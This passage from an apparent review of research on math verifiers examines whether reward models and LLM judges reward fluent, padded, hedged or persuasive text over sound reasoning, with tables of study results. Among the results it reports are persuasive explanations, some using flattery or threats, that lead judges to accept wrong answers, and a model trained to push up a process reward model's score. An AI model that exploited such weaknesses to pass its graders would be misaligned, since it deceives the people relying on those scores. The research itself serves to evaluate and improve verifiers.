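Fein and colleagues also compared plain answers, such as "The answer is 48", with the same answers preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Across four sets of questions, hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy in choosing it over a plain wrong answer by 22.6 points on average. On grade-school mathematics, all five models chose the plain wrong answer more often than the hedged correct one. Skywork-Llama-8B chose the hedged correct answer only 26.5% of the time.

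Removing a "hedging" direction, found the same way as the length direction, raised this to 68.1%. The model could therefore already recognise the correct answer to some extent, but the wording had more effect on its ranking. This is direct evidence that wording alone can put a wrong answer above a right one, even in recent models that score padded answers lower. However, these were one-line answers with no reasoning, and an assured tone is only one part of fluent writing.

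The evidence on familiar phrasing is weaker. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable a chat response was under each of ten language models than under the other nine, then correlated this with the reward models' scores. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size and reached 0.37 for one pair of models. Differences in quality could contribute to these correlations, because the study compared existing responses instead of rewording them.

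### A judge that rejects long steps

In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) studied a prompted judge instead of a trained reward model. They had gpt-5.4-mini rate 594,690 steps from Lightman and colleagues' collection as sound or unsound, then compared its ratings with the human labels, counting steps that people had marked neutral as unsound.

For steps of up to 200 characters, the judge's pass rate was 7 to 10 percentage points below the human one. For steps of 200 to 500 characters, people marked 92.1% as sound but the judge passed only 62.2%, a gap of 29.9 points. The gap was also about 30 points for the few longer steps. A search that relied on this judge would prune many long, valid steps, which is the opposite of what CoLD would predict.

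The human labels make it unlikely that the long steps were worse. But Murugaboopathy and colleagues observed existing steps and did not change their length, so something else about long steps could explain the gap. The main candidate is position, because long steps tend to come late and GPT-5-mini gets stricter as a solution goes on. It passed 2.7 points more steps than people did in the first fifth of a solution, 17.2 points fewer in the fourth fifth and 32.2 points fewer in the last. Across 1,000 test steps, the judge's error had a correlation of −0.25 with position and only −0.03 with length, but the correlation with length would be small in any case because only 3% of steps exceed 200 characters.

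By a rough calculation, position alone could produce the 29.9-point gap only if about 85% of long steps fell in the last fifth and the rest in the fifth before it. That is possible but seems extreme, because the last fifth contains only 8% of all steps.

The type of step makes this explanation more plausible. Calculations tend to be the longest steps, and GPT-5-mini is especially strict about them, with gaps of 21.0 points in the fourth fifth and 34.4 in the last. If every long step were a calculation, the explanation would work with about two thirds of them in the last fifth. *LUCID* reports the length and position results separately, so we can't tell from its figures how much of the gap remains when both type and position are fixed.

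Problem difficulty is even harder to rule out as an explanation. The collection lacks difficulty ratings, so Murugaboopathy and colleagues assigned every problem the same medium level. Long steps may come from harder problems or contain more reasoning. A judge that rejects steps it can't follow would then appear biased against length even if length itself had no effect.

GPT-5-mini also had trouble telling sound steps from unsound ones. On the 1,000 test steps, it flagged 21% of the unsound steps and 16% of the sound ones. Its strictness towards long steps is therefore not evidence that it checks them better.

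### Why the results differ

The direction of the effect is not consistently related to the model's age. DeBERTa is the oldest of the five reward models and the only one to reward padding, but Zhang and colleagues' PRM dates from 2025 and also chose long solutions until Zheng and colleagues corrected it. Whether a verifier scores steps or whole solutions also seems to matter little. CoLD's PRMs and GPT-5-mini both score steps, but the effect differs in direction between them. It also differs between DeBERTa and the newer reward models, which all score whole solutions.

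Training data is the explanation that best fits the pattern. The three Skywork models range from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and use different base models, but they share a training recipe, and all three give padded text lower scores. Their developers had curated the data to remove a preference for length. The people who labelled steps for PRMs judged correctness, which does not balance length. This explanation is tentative because the models also differ in other ways. It is less clear whether GPT-5-mini fits, because OpenAI has not published its training data. Its result is also weaker evidence than the Skywork and PRM results, because nobody changed the text.

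These studies also lengthened solutions in different ways. Zheng and colleagues kept the number of steps the same and scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step, so lengthening the steps could raise a solution's score only if longer steps scored higher. Fein and colleagues' rewrites could add steps as well as words. A verifier that multiplies step scores, as Lightman and colleagues' does, could give wordy steps higher scores and still give lower scores to solutions with many steps.

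### The comparison that would settle it

A decisive test would have a verifier rank three solutions to the same problem: a terse correct one, a terse wrong one (such as "+20% − 20% = 0, so 50 euros" in the price example), and a long, fluent rewrite of the wrong one. If the verifier ranks the correct solution above the terse wrong one but below the long wrong one, the rewriting caused the error.

People would have to check that the rewriting had neither fixed the mistake nor added another. The test should also include a wrong solution lengthened only by repetition, to separate the effect of length from that of fluency. Spelling out a mistake can make it easier to spot, so a lower score for the long version would not necessarily mean that the verifier penalizes length.

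Much of the material already exists. CoLD's sets of 16 can contain lengthened wrong solutions alongside short correct ones, but the accuracy of the final choice doesn't measure how often the PRM scored the wrong ones higher. Fein and colleagues would only need to run their incorrect solutions through the same rewriting prompt.

Their figures allow a rough prediction if we assume that the differences between scores follow a bell curve and that lengthening a wrong solution shifts its score as much as lengthening a correct one. DeBERTa would then score a short correct solution above a long wrong one only about 16% of the time, down from 49.5% when both are short. Skywork-Qwen-8B would score the correct solution higher about 93% of the time, up from 84.9%.

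## Experiments that break the reasoning and keep it fluent

An experimenter can test whether a verifier catches errors in well-written text by editing a solution so that it still reads well but its reasoning is no longer valid. A verifier that relies on fluency should score the edited version about as highly as the original.

A program can break a solution's reasoning by swapping a number or deleting a line. Such edits are exact and repeatable, but some are trivial. A language model can write a more natural mistake, but the mistake may be harmless. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) prompts a model to give a correct answer with a wrong explanation, without hinting that the explanation is wrong. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.5 to damage formal proofs, where a proof checker can confirm that the result fails. In ordinary mathematical prose, someone has to check that the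 edit broke the reasoning. The experimenter also needs the verifier's scores on unedited solutions, because a verifier that rejects everything would catch every edit.

### Removing or swapping the question

The simplest edit is to delete the question, which tests whether the verifier works out the answer for itself.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model write 16 solutions to each problem in four collections, from grade-school to olympiad level. A Skywork PRM then chose one solution per problem. The table shows how often the chosen solution was correct, averaged over the collections. (Two of the published averages do not match the figures they summarise, so these are the means of the four separate results.)

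| What the PRM saw | 1.5-billion-parameter PRM | 7-billion-parameter PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Question and whole solution | 66.5% | 67.4% |
| Solution without the question | 66.1% | 67.2% |
| Solution with another problem's question | 65.4% | 64.5% |
| Question and second half of the solution | 65.5% | 66.4% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 64.6% | 65.5% |

Deleting the question lowered the score by less than half a point, while deleting half of the solution lowered it by one or two. But the generator scored 64.4% without any PRM, so the PRMs had added only two or three points in the first place, and differences of a few tenths could be due to chance.

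The scores themselves showed a similar pattern. Deleting the question generally changed them less than cutting steps or replacing the numbers in the question did. Replacing the numbers had its largest effect on GSM8K. Xu and colleagues did not run best-of-N with the changed numbers.

The second experiment left more room for a difference between conditions. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 24.8% accuracy alone and 35.2% when an outcome reward model picked the best of eight solutions. When the reward model received the solutions without the question, accuracy was 32.2%, which removed 3 of the about 10 points gained. Cutting either half of the solution lowered accuracy by about as much. When the reward model received another problem's question, accuracy fell to 24.0%, slightly below the generator alone. A process reward model trained on similar data gave 33.0% with the correct question,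 31.1% without it and 23.2% with the wrong one.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score solutions for consistency, and that understanding the question matters less than people assume. But the verifiers clearly do use the question, because giving them the wrong one does more harm than leaving it out.

Deleting the question may also do little damage because a solution usually restates it. In the price example, the correct solution, "50 × 1.2 = 60, 60 × 0.8 = 48", contains the starting price and both percentages, so a verifier can check both multiplications without seeing the question. It could not catch a solution that misread the price as 40 euros and then calculated correctly. If most wrong candidates contain calculation errors and few misread the question, even a verifier that checked every step perfectly would lose little without the question.

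Sorting the wrong candidates by type of mistake would show whether these verifiers check steps. A verifier that does should still reject bad arithmetic when the question is removed, but should no longer be able to reject misreadings of the question. Without that comparison, the result shows only that these verifiers can make most of their choices without solving the problem from the question.

The effect of cutting steps is also hard to interpret. The second half of a solution contains the final answer and many of the mistakes, so even a careful human would be worse at choosing between solutions without it.

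### Harmless and harmful edits compared

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, compared edits that should not affect a score with edits that should. They started from the solutions in *ProcessBench* and had GPT-4o make most of the changes. Two 7-billion-parameter PRMs, one from Qwen and one from Skywork, scored the original and edited versions on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the average changes in score:

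| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Padding | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Shortening | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Inserting a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Changing the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Substituting another problem's question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Deleting the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

On average, a false assumption in fluent prose lowered the score from Qwen's PRM by 0.78, while no change of wording lowered it by more than 0.03. For this PRM, these results count against Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that current PRMs are "fluency detectors" rather than reasoning verifiers, because a fluency detector would not have penalized the false assumption.

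Skywork's drop of 0.15 fits their description better, though it is still five times the effect of padding. But a small drop may be appropriate for this model. It is a value model, so it estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, and Tiwari and colleagues took its score at the last step. In one of their examples, the edit adds "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" to the first step of a remainder problem. If the later steps ignore this assumption and still reach the right answer, the chance of success remains high. Qwen's PRM looks for the first wrong step and gives a solution the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one bad sentence is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

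The checks on the edits could also make the PRMs look worse than they are. GPT-4o checked that each intended fault was present, but people inspected only the pairs whose scores moved by more than 0.5. A harmless "false assumption" would probably leave the score unchanged, so no person would have inspected it.

The PRMs may still prefer fluent text. All four rewordings were fluent, so they can't show how the PRMs would score clumsy text. Tiwari and colleagues also base their conclusion on other experiments, including training runs in which a model learned to raise a PRM's score, but the edits alone give little support to the idea that PRMs respond to fluency instead of logic.

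The evidence on mismatched questions is also inconsistent. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalises them, with a peak at a drop of about 0.8, and that Qwen largely fails to. But in their table of averages, Skywork's drop is 0.20 and Qwen's is larger. If no score rose, at most a quarter of Skywork's scores can have fallen by 0.8. The text and the table can't both be right as they stand, so it is unclear which PRM is better at detecting a mismatched question.

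A caption also describes Qwen as missing false assumptions, despite the average drop of 0.78. The main text fits that average better. It describes two groups of solutions, one whose scores fell by about 1 and another whose scores barely changed. If every solution fell into one of these groups, Qwen would have caught about 78% of the false assumptions and missed 22%. Even at that rate, a search that scores thousands of steps would miss many faults.

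Changing the numbers gave the clearest result, because it strongly affected both PRMs' scores and Xu and colleagues found the same effect. This shows that the PRMs compare the solution with the question, at least in its details. But a verifier could detect that the question has an 8 where the solution has a 3 without following the argument.

### One wrong number in a long solution

LLM judges can react much less to damage inside a solution. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, examined CoT-Pass@k, a variant of Pass@k, which is coverage with k attempts per problem. CoT-Pass@k counts an attempt with a correct answer only if an LLM judge also approves its reasoning, or chain of thought, to exclude lucky guesses.

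The experiment used 720 correct solutions by two small Qwen3.5 models to exam and competition problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. A program made four edited versions of each, for 3,600 texts including the originals. Three judge models each assessed every text three times, and the majority of a judge's three verdicts counted. The judges were DeepSeek's V4-Flash, Qwen3.6 and the smallest, R1-distill, which has 8 billion parameters and was also the judge in the original CoT-Pass@k work. The table shows each edit on the price example and the share of real solutions that each judge accepted.

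| Version | In the price example | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 50 × 1.2 = 60; 60 × 0.8 = 48; answer 48 | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 50 × 1.2 = **61**; 60 × 0.8 = 48; answer 48 | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter deleted, answer kept | 50 × 1.2 = 60; answer 48 | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 50 × 1.2 = 60; 60 × 0.8 = 48; answer **49** | 18% | 34% | 71% |
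| Answer changed wherever it appears | 50 × 1.2 = 60; 60 × 0.8 = **49**; answer **49** | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle of the reasoning had no detectable effect on any judge, although the judges had instructions to check the calculations and to report faults in the reasoning even if the final answer was correct. The size of the change made no difference, and the pattern was the same on all five sets of problems.

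When the program changed only the final answer to a wrong one, V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rejected most solutions. Both accepted more when it also changed the reasoning to agree with the wrong answer, although this version contains more errors, and Qwen3.6 accepted just over half. R1-distill accepted most solutions in either version, but somewhat fewer when the reasoning agreed with the wrong answer.

### Does an isolated slip spoil a solution?

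The judges may have been right to overlook the changed number. In "50 × 1.2 = 61; 60 × 0.8 = 48", the second calculation uses 60, so the 61 looks like a typing error and the rest of the argument still holds. The real solutions had a median length of 12,000 to 24,000 tokens on four of the five problem sets, so a single changed number could easily be in a side calculation or an abandoned attempt. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps depended on the numbers they changed.

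They reply that leniency towards slips can't explain why two judges accepted a wrong answer more often when more of the reasoning was wrong. This is a good argument that agreement between the reasoning and the answer influences these judges, but it doesn't show that the number they overlooked in the middle mattered.

More serious faults make a better test, because a judge's failure to penalize them is harder to dismiss as tolerance of typing errors. Taşaltı and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues (2026), who paired valid answers with invalid reasoning and found that leading judges rated up to half of these solutions flawless.

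In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) found that judges can do much better. From Lightman and colleagues' collection, they took 450 solutions in which people had approved every step. A language model then replaced one step near the middle of each solution with a plausible one that did not follow from the steps before it. In one test, the judge was given the solution up to and including that step and had to decide whether the step followed. In the other, it was given the whole solution and had to find any faulty step. The table shows how often each judge reported a fault in the altered version and, wrongly, in the original.

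| Judge | One step: altered | One step: original | Whole solution: altered | Whole solution: original | Right step named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 11% | 89% | 55% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95% | 30% | 88% | 49% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 10% | 94% | 40% | 68% |

When asked about a single step, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini caught most faults and raised few false alarms. Given whole solutions, all three judges still reported most of the faults, but they also reported faults in 40% to 55% of the correct solutions. A search that relied on those verdicts would discard about half of its correct candidates.

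Several differences could explain why these judges caught so much more than those in the CoT-Pass@k study. The solutions were short, with a median of 13 steps, and the edit changed the meaning of a whole step. The judges were also prompted specifically to look for a step that did not follow, which may have encouraged them to find one. They were different models as well, so the comparison can't isolate any one cause.

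The faults that o4-mini missed give some support to a weaker form of the fluency hypothesis. Mathematical symbols made up about 14% of the altered steps it accepted and 24% of those it caught. Faults in words may be harder to check than faults in equations. If so, the judge would be more likely to miss "the two changes cancel" than "50 × 1.2 = 61", even if it did not favor fluent prose. Mittal and Arike did not write the same fault in both words and symbols, so other differences between the steps could also explain the result.

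### Missing premises and excused errors

Mittal and Arike suggest, based on o4-mini's explanations, that the judge falls back on plausibility when it misses a fault. It tended to describe the faulty steps it accepted as valid or natural continuations, and the ones it caught as contradicting something earlier. This is weak evidence, because a judge that accepts a step will describe it approvingly whatever the reason for its verdict.

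Deleting steps gives firmer evidence that judges are lenient about missing steps. Mittal and Arike removed up to 70% of the middle steps and asked the judges to rate, from 0 to 4, how much of the necessary reasoning was present. With 70% of those steps gone, the average ratings were between 2.9 and 3.3. GPT-4.1 gave an average of 2.2 when it could see the original solution and a list of what was missing. This reference rating comes from a model rather than a human, but it shows that the same judge gave higher ratings without the solution and list.

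*LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which LLM judges appear to have filled such a gap themselves. Its logic puzzles state every fact and rule, so a theorem prover can test each step. In one puzzle, the conclusion "Controlled" follows from "Operational" and "Dispensers" only with Rule 5. A model's proof cited the two facts but left out the rule. The prover rejected the step, but the LLM judges accepted it.

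Rule 5 was among the puzzle's premises, so the conclusion was true and many human readers would have let the omission pass. Filling in a missing premise becomes dangerous when that premise is false. For an item that starts at 50 euros, a solution might go straight from "up 20%, then down 20%" to "so the price is 50 euros". A judge that silently supplies "equal percentages cancel" would be adding the false premise itself.

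Judges also make the opposite error of rejecting valid steps. In another example from Wu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rejected a step that combined several inferences, but the prover confirmed that the step was valid. This kind of error could make a search discard a short correct path. On whole proofs, three LLM judges agreed with human annotators 71% to 84% of the time, but Wu and colleagues do not report which of the two errors was more common.

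Sometimes a judge finds the fault and gives a high mark anyway. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), four LLM judges marked 224 exam answers by high-school students, using a reference solution and a marking scheme. The best judge (Qwen 3.5 Plus) differed from the expert mark by two points or more on 26% of answers, and the worst (DeepSeek-V3.2) did so on 49%. When a second person marked 50 of the answers, none of the marks differed by that much.

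One student replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x*. Gemini 3 Pro labelled this a major error but gave credit for later work on the wrong function, awarding 11 points out of 14 where the expert gave 2. In another answer, Gemini flagged an incomplete proof and a wrong sum, yet gave 10 points where the expert gave 5. Kwok and colleagues' judge similarly mentioned the missing check on a database query but treated it as minor.

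A judge can also treat a correct result as evidence that the work behind it was sound. One student found the right area of a triangle without showing the algebra that determined its sides. Gemini gave full marks on the grounds that the student must have done this step, while the expert gave 9 out of 14.

These marks partly reflect a disagreement about how much credit to give for work that follows from an error, rather than a failure to see the error. But the effect is similar for a search that ranks candidates by their marks. Telling the judge to be careful didn't help. When Mao and colleagues added an explicit verification phase to the prompt, Gemini's share of errors of two points or more rose from 29% to 35%.

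Fluency is an unlikely explanation here, because the students' answers were often less polished than model-written ones. Gemini made large errors on 29% of the students' answers, compared with 13% of model-written solutions to the same problems. Mao and colleagues also took 72 answers that the judge had marked inaccurately and rewrote them in a standard format while keeping their logic. The marks for 89% of the rewritten answers were still off by at least two points. The small improvement could be chance, since they had selected answers on which the judge had already done badly.

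### Answers and agreement instead of style

Many of these results fit a rival to the fluency hypothesis, in which style has little influence on verifiers. Instead, they rely mainly on the final answer and on whether the parts of a solution agree with each other and with the question. This would explain why changing numbers in the question lowered PRM scores while rewording hardly did, and why two judges rejected wrong answers but missed a wrong number in the steps leading to a right answer.

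A judge may reject "answer 49" because the line above it ends in 48, which requires no mathematics, or because it has worked out that the answer is 48. Changing the answer throughout the solution helps separate these reasons by removing most of the visible conflict. V4-Flash still rejected 75% of these solutions, compared with 82% when the conflict was obvious. Its rejections must usually have had another basis, such as computing the right answer or detecting where the altered number no longer followed. Qwen3.6's rejections fell from 66% to 46%, so its verdicts depended more on whether the final answer agreed with the steps before it. Taşaltı and colleagues write that this agreement dominates the verdicts of both judges, which seems too strong for V4-Flash.

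Their study also contains evidence that a judge can object to reasoning that leads to a right answer. Among solutions with correct final answers, Qwen3.6 approved 95% of those by recent models but only 62% of those by older Qwen2.5 models. The answer alone can't explain this difference, so the judge was responding to something in the reasoning, even though it missed the inserted errors. Nobody checked how many of the rejections were justified.

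In the price example, a verifier that checks for internal consistency should accept the terse "+20% − 20% = 0, so 50 euros" as readily as the fluent version, since neither contradicts itself, whereas a verifier that favours fluent text should accept the fluent version more readily.

A verifier that relies on the final answer loses its main evidence when a search uses it to score a first step, because a partial path has no final answer. The results from Xu and colleagues are consistent with this. The Skywork PRMs improved on the generator by 0.2 and 1.1 points when given only the first half of each solution, compared with 2.1 and 3.0 when given all of it. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because many mistakes come in the second half. But Mittal and Arike's judges did well at checking whether one step followed from the steps before it, without being shown how the solution ended. A judge that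 misses faults in a finished solution may therefore still be useful in a search that checks steps one at a time.

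## Experiments that add an explanation to a fixed answer

Some experiments keep the answer fixed and compare a judge's verdicts on it with and without an explanation. If the answer changed too, it would be hard to separate the explanation's effect from the answer's, because judges often base their verdicts on the final answer regardless of the argument for it, as *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) also found.

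### Factual questions and mathematics

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten language models judge the same answers with and without the accompanying reasoning. The answers came from Qwen3-8B, which got 23.2% of 500 short factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset right. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers, it accepted 57.8% as correct without the reasoning and 88.0% with it. DeepSeek-V3.1 became stricter, accepting 55.8% without the reasoning and 35.4% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 75.8% of the answers correctly without the reasoning and 84.0% with it.

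Tu and colleagues conclude that reasoning easily sways weak judges, while strong judges can partly use it as evidence. They suspect that reasoning misleads weak judges because it can stay coherent after an early error. For example, when asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video was, Qwen3-8B started from the wrong album, named the wrong woman, and gave a consistent story about a fan with a connection to the band.

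In mathematics, whether the reasoning appears to help a verifier depends largely on the share of answers that are right. On GSM8K, where 94.0% of the answers were right, adding the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a verifier from 75.2% to 94.6%, but only because the model then accepted almost every answer. It accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12 without the reasoning.

A set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers to MATH500 problems removes this advantage. When reasoning was added, Qwen3-14B's agreement fell from 80.0% to 56.4%, as it accepted 61 of the wrong answers, up from 24. GPT-4o's agreement fell from 95.7% to 90.0%. Llama3-8B's rose from 52.9% to 63.6%, mainly because it accepted 68 of the right answers, up from 56, so reasoning did not harm every weak judge.

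The prompt told judges to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, with no other words, so they could not work through a problem in writing. A rejection meant only that the judge was not sure the answer was correct.

### Discriminability and criterion

A judge can agree with the truth more often because it has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or because it has become stricter on a set where most answers are wrong. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that each answer gives the judge some amount of evidence that the answer is right, and that the judge accepts any answer whose evidence exceeds a threshold. Right answers give more evidence on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap.

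Discriminability, written *d′*, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A lower *c* means that the judge accepts more readily. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, which assume that both groups follow bell curves of equal width:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

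*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *H* is the share of right answers that the judge accepts and *F* is the share of wrong ones. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A judge that accepts 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones has a *d′* of 2 and a *c* of 0. If its threshold drops by one standard deviation, it accepts 98% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Its *d′* is still 2, but *c* is now −1.

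Tu and colleagues report the error rates needed to calculate both measures. The table shows these measures for Natural Questions, without and then with the reasoning.

| Answers written by | Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 1.0 → 0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 1.5 → 1.4 |
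| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 1.9 → 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 23% → 91% | 74% → 98% | 1.4 → 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 17% → 87% | 94% → 97% | 2.5 → 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% → 63% | 92% → 78% | 2.6 → 0.4 |

Neither strong judge became better at telling Qwen3-8B's right answers from its wrong ones. Claude rejected far more answers, both right and wrong, which raised its agreement with the truth because more than three quarters of the answers were wrong. The small declines in *d′* may be due to chance, since only 116 of the answers were right.

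Qwen3-8B's reasoning often included hesitant phrases such as "Hmm" and "I need to make sure". These may have made the stronger judges stricter, much as a hedge lowered scores in Fein and colleagues' experiment. Tu and colleagues did not test this by removing the hesitation.

### A stronger generator

DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning had a much worse effect. GPT-4o accepted 17% of DeepSeek's wrong answers when it saw only the answers and 87% when it also saw the reasoning. With the reasoning, Claude accepted more of the wrong answers and fewer of the right ones, and its agreement with the truth fell from 90.0% to 55.8%. That drop is too large to be chance, and a change in Claude's acceptance threshold can't explain it, because that would have moved both acceptance rates in the same direction.

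Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong. They did not edit the reasoning to find out which features mattered, so their results don't show that fluency caused the judge's errors. The reasoning could also have supplied false facts that the judge couldn't check.

Stronger generators also make mistakes that are harder to catch in general. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15 models as both generators and judges on 12 sets of problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. When the generator was stronger, judges rejected a substantially smaller share of its wrong solutions and accepted only a slightly larger share of its right ones. The judges always saw the reasoning, so the study does not show how much of the difficulty came from the explanation and how much from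 a more believable wrong answer.

### True but irrelevant facts

To test whether fluency drives these verdicts, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements into Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun every 365 days. In this set, 44.8% of the answers were right. The table shows the share of answers that each judge passed.

| Judge | Answer only | Original reasoning | Facts at the start | Facts at the end |
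|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

Adding four irrelevant sentences to the start of the reasoning eliminated its entire effect on Qwen3-8B. The added sentences are fluent but interrupt the argument, so the experiment shows that judges respond to relevance and coherence, but provides little evidence about whether they respond to polished writing.

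DeepSeek-V3.1 passed only 1.0% of the answers, so it must have rejected nearly all the right ones. Its low pass rate therefore doesn't show better judgment. When Tu and colleagues also made the inserted facts false, Qwen3-8B's pass rate fell further, to 47.6%, but GPT-4o's rose from 18.4% to 23.4%.

### Explanations for answers about images

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled version with 14 judges that can read images. Their benchmark, JUPE, pairs medical images, charts and other pictures with questions. GPT-5.4 mini answered each of 180 questions once, getting 84 right and 96 wrong. The judges always received the image, the question and the answer, and only the explanation varied.

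The explanations were 80 to 100 words long. Some were the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini wrote with its answer, and others were plain justifications written afterwards. A third group used 41 persuasion techniques, including flattery and threats.

Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. Plain justifications lowered this rate by 12.7 percentage points, the original reasoning by 13.8 and the persuasive versions by 12.5. The judges also rejected fewer right answers, with that rate falling by 10.7 to 11.6 points from 23.3%. These two changes largely offset each other in accuracy, which dropped by less than two points, so measuring only accuracy would have missed most of the change.

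The average criterion moved towards acceptance by 0.39 to 0.45 standard deviations, depending on the type of explanation. Average *d′* changed by +0.04 to +0.09, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. On average, the explanations made the judges more lenient but did not clearly change how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

Persuasive explanations sometimes misled the judges even when they knew the answer. In a separate test on easy questions, the judges answered 93.2% correctly themselves and rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers. Adding persuasive explanations lowered the rejection rate to 77%.

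### Empty and mismatched explanations

Cai and colleagues used two controls to check whether any accompanying text would have the same effect. The empty explanation was a fixed paragraph about carefully examining the image and considering all relevant factors, with no details about the question. It moved the criterion towards rejection by only 0.08. The mismatched explanation, which was the reasoning for a different question of the same type, moved the criterion towards rejection by 0.95, and the judges then rejected 54.0% of correct answers.

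These controls are fairly strong evidence that the judges were not simply favoring smooth text. The empty paragraph had the lowest GPT-2 perplexity of any text in the experiment, but it did not make the judges more lenient. People scored the mismatched reasoning 4.1 out of 5 for readability, not far below the 4.8 for the plausible explanations they rated, yet it made the judges less lenient. The plausible explanations all argued for the answer being judged. More persuasive wording did not add to their effect, since the 41 techniques' ratings for rhetoric were uncorrelated with how much they reduced rejections of wrong answers.

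### Two judges that resisted

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when given plausible explanations, with increases ranging from slight to clear. Gemini 3.1 Pro's criterion moved towards rejection by about 0.12 with every type of plausible explanation and by 0.11 with the empty paragraph. This shift seems to have come largely from the presence of text rather than from the argument.

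GPT-5.6 Luna's *d′* rose by between 0.22 and 0.50 with plausible explanations. It also rose by 0.29 with the empty paragraph, so much of the gain probably did not come from the content. Luna was not completely resistant to misleading explanations. On a second set of questions, about objects in everyday scenes, plain justifications lowered the share of wrong answers it rejected from 75.0% to 70.8%.

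### Warning the judge or making it solve the problem

Cai and colleagues tried adding a single sentence to the prompts of ten judges. These are the average shares of answers they rejected when the explanations were persuasive:

| Added instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
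| Determine your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| Be conservative in accepting | 30.4% | 14.3% |

Without any explanation, the same judges had rejected 40.2% of wrong answers, so the warnings recovered less than a tenth of the loss. Asking for conservative judgments worked best, but mostly by making judges stricter. Gemma 3-12B rejected 48.5% of wrong answers, up from 25.8%, but it also rejected 24.8% of right ones, up from 9.8%, and its *d′* stayed at 0.64.

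The instruction to solve the problem first was a weak test of that idea, because the prompt told the judge to output only its verdict, leaving it no space to write out a solution. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) suggests that this matters. In that study, Qwen3-14B answered questions after reading outdated reasoning that conflicted with the current evidence. It followed the outdated reasoning 73.6% of the time when told to check it, and 72.2% of the time without that instruction. When it reasoned afresh, it followed the current evidence 86.6% of the time.

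In JUPE, however, the effect persisted when models wrote out an assessment first. Six open models reasoned before giving one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". Explanations raised their ratings of wrong answers by 10 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 points when they gave a verdict without reasoning first. The rise was 20 to 23 points when the answer and explanation formed a single response, which is how a search usually presents a solution.

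### Explanations that make judges stricter

More explanation can also move the criterion towards rejection. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five judges check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, which always included the evidence needed to catch an error. Some recommendations came with an account of the checks the assistant had supposedly made. The judges wrongly rejected 39% of good recommendations when there was no account and 60% when there was a detailed one. They caught at least 99% of the errors in both cases, and *d′* stayed between 2.2 and 2.7.

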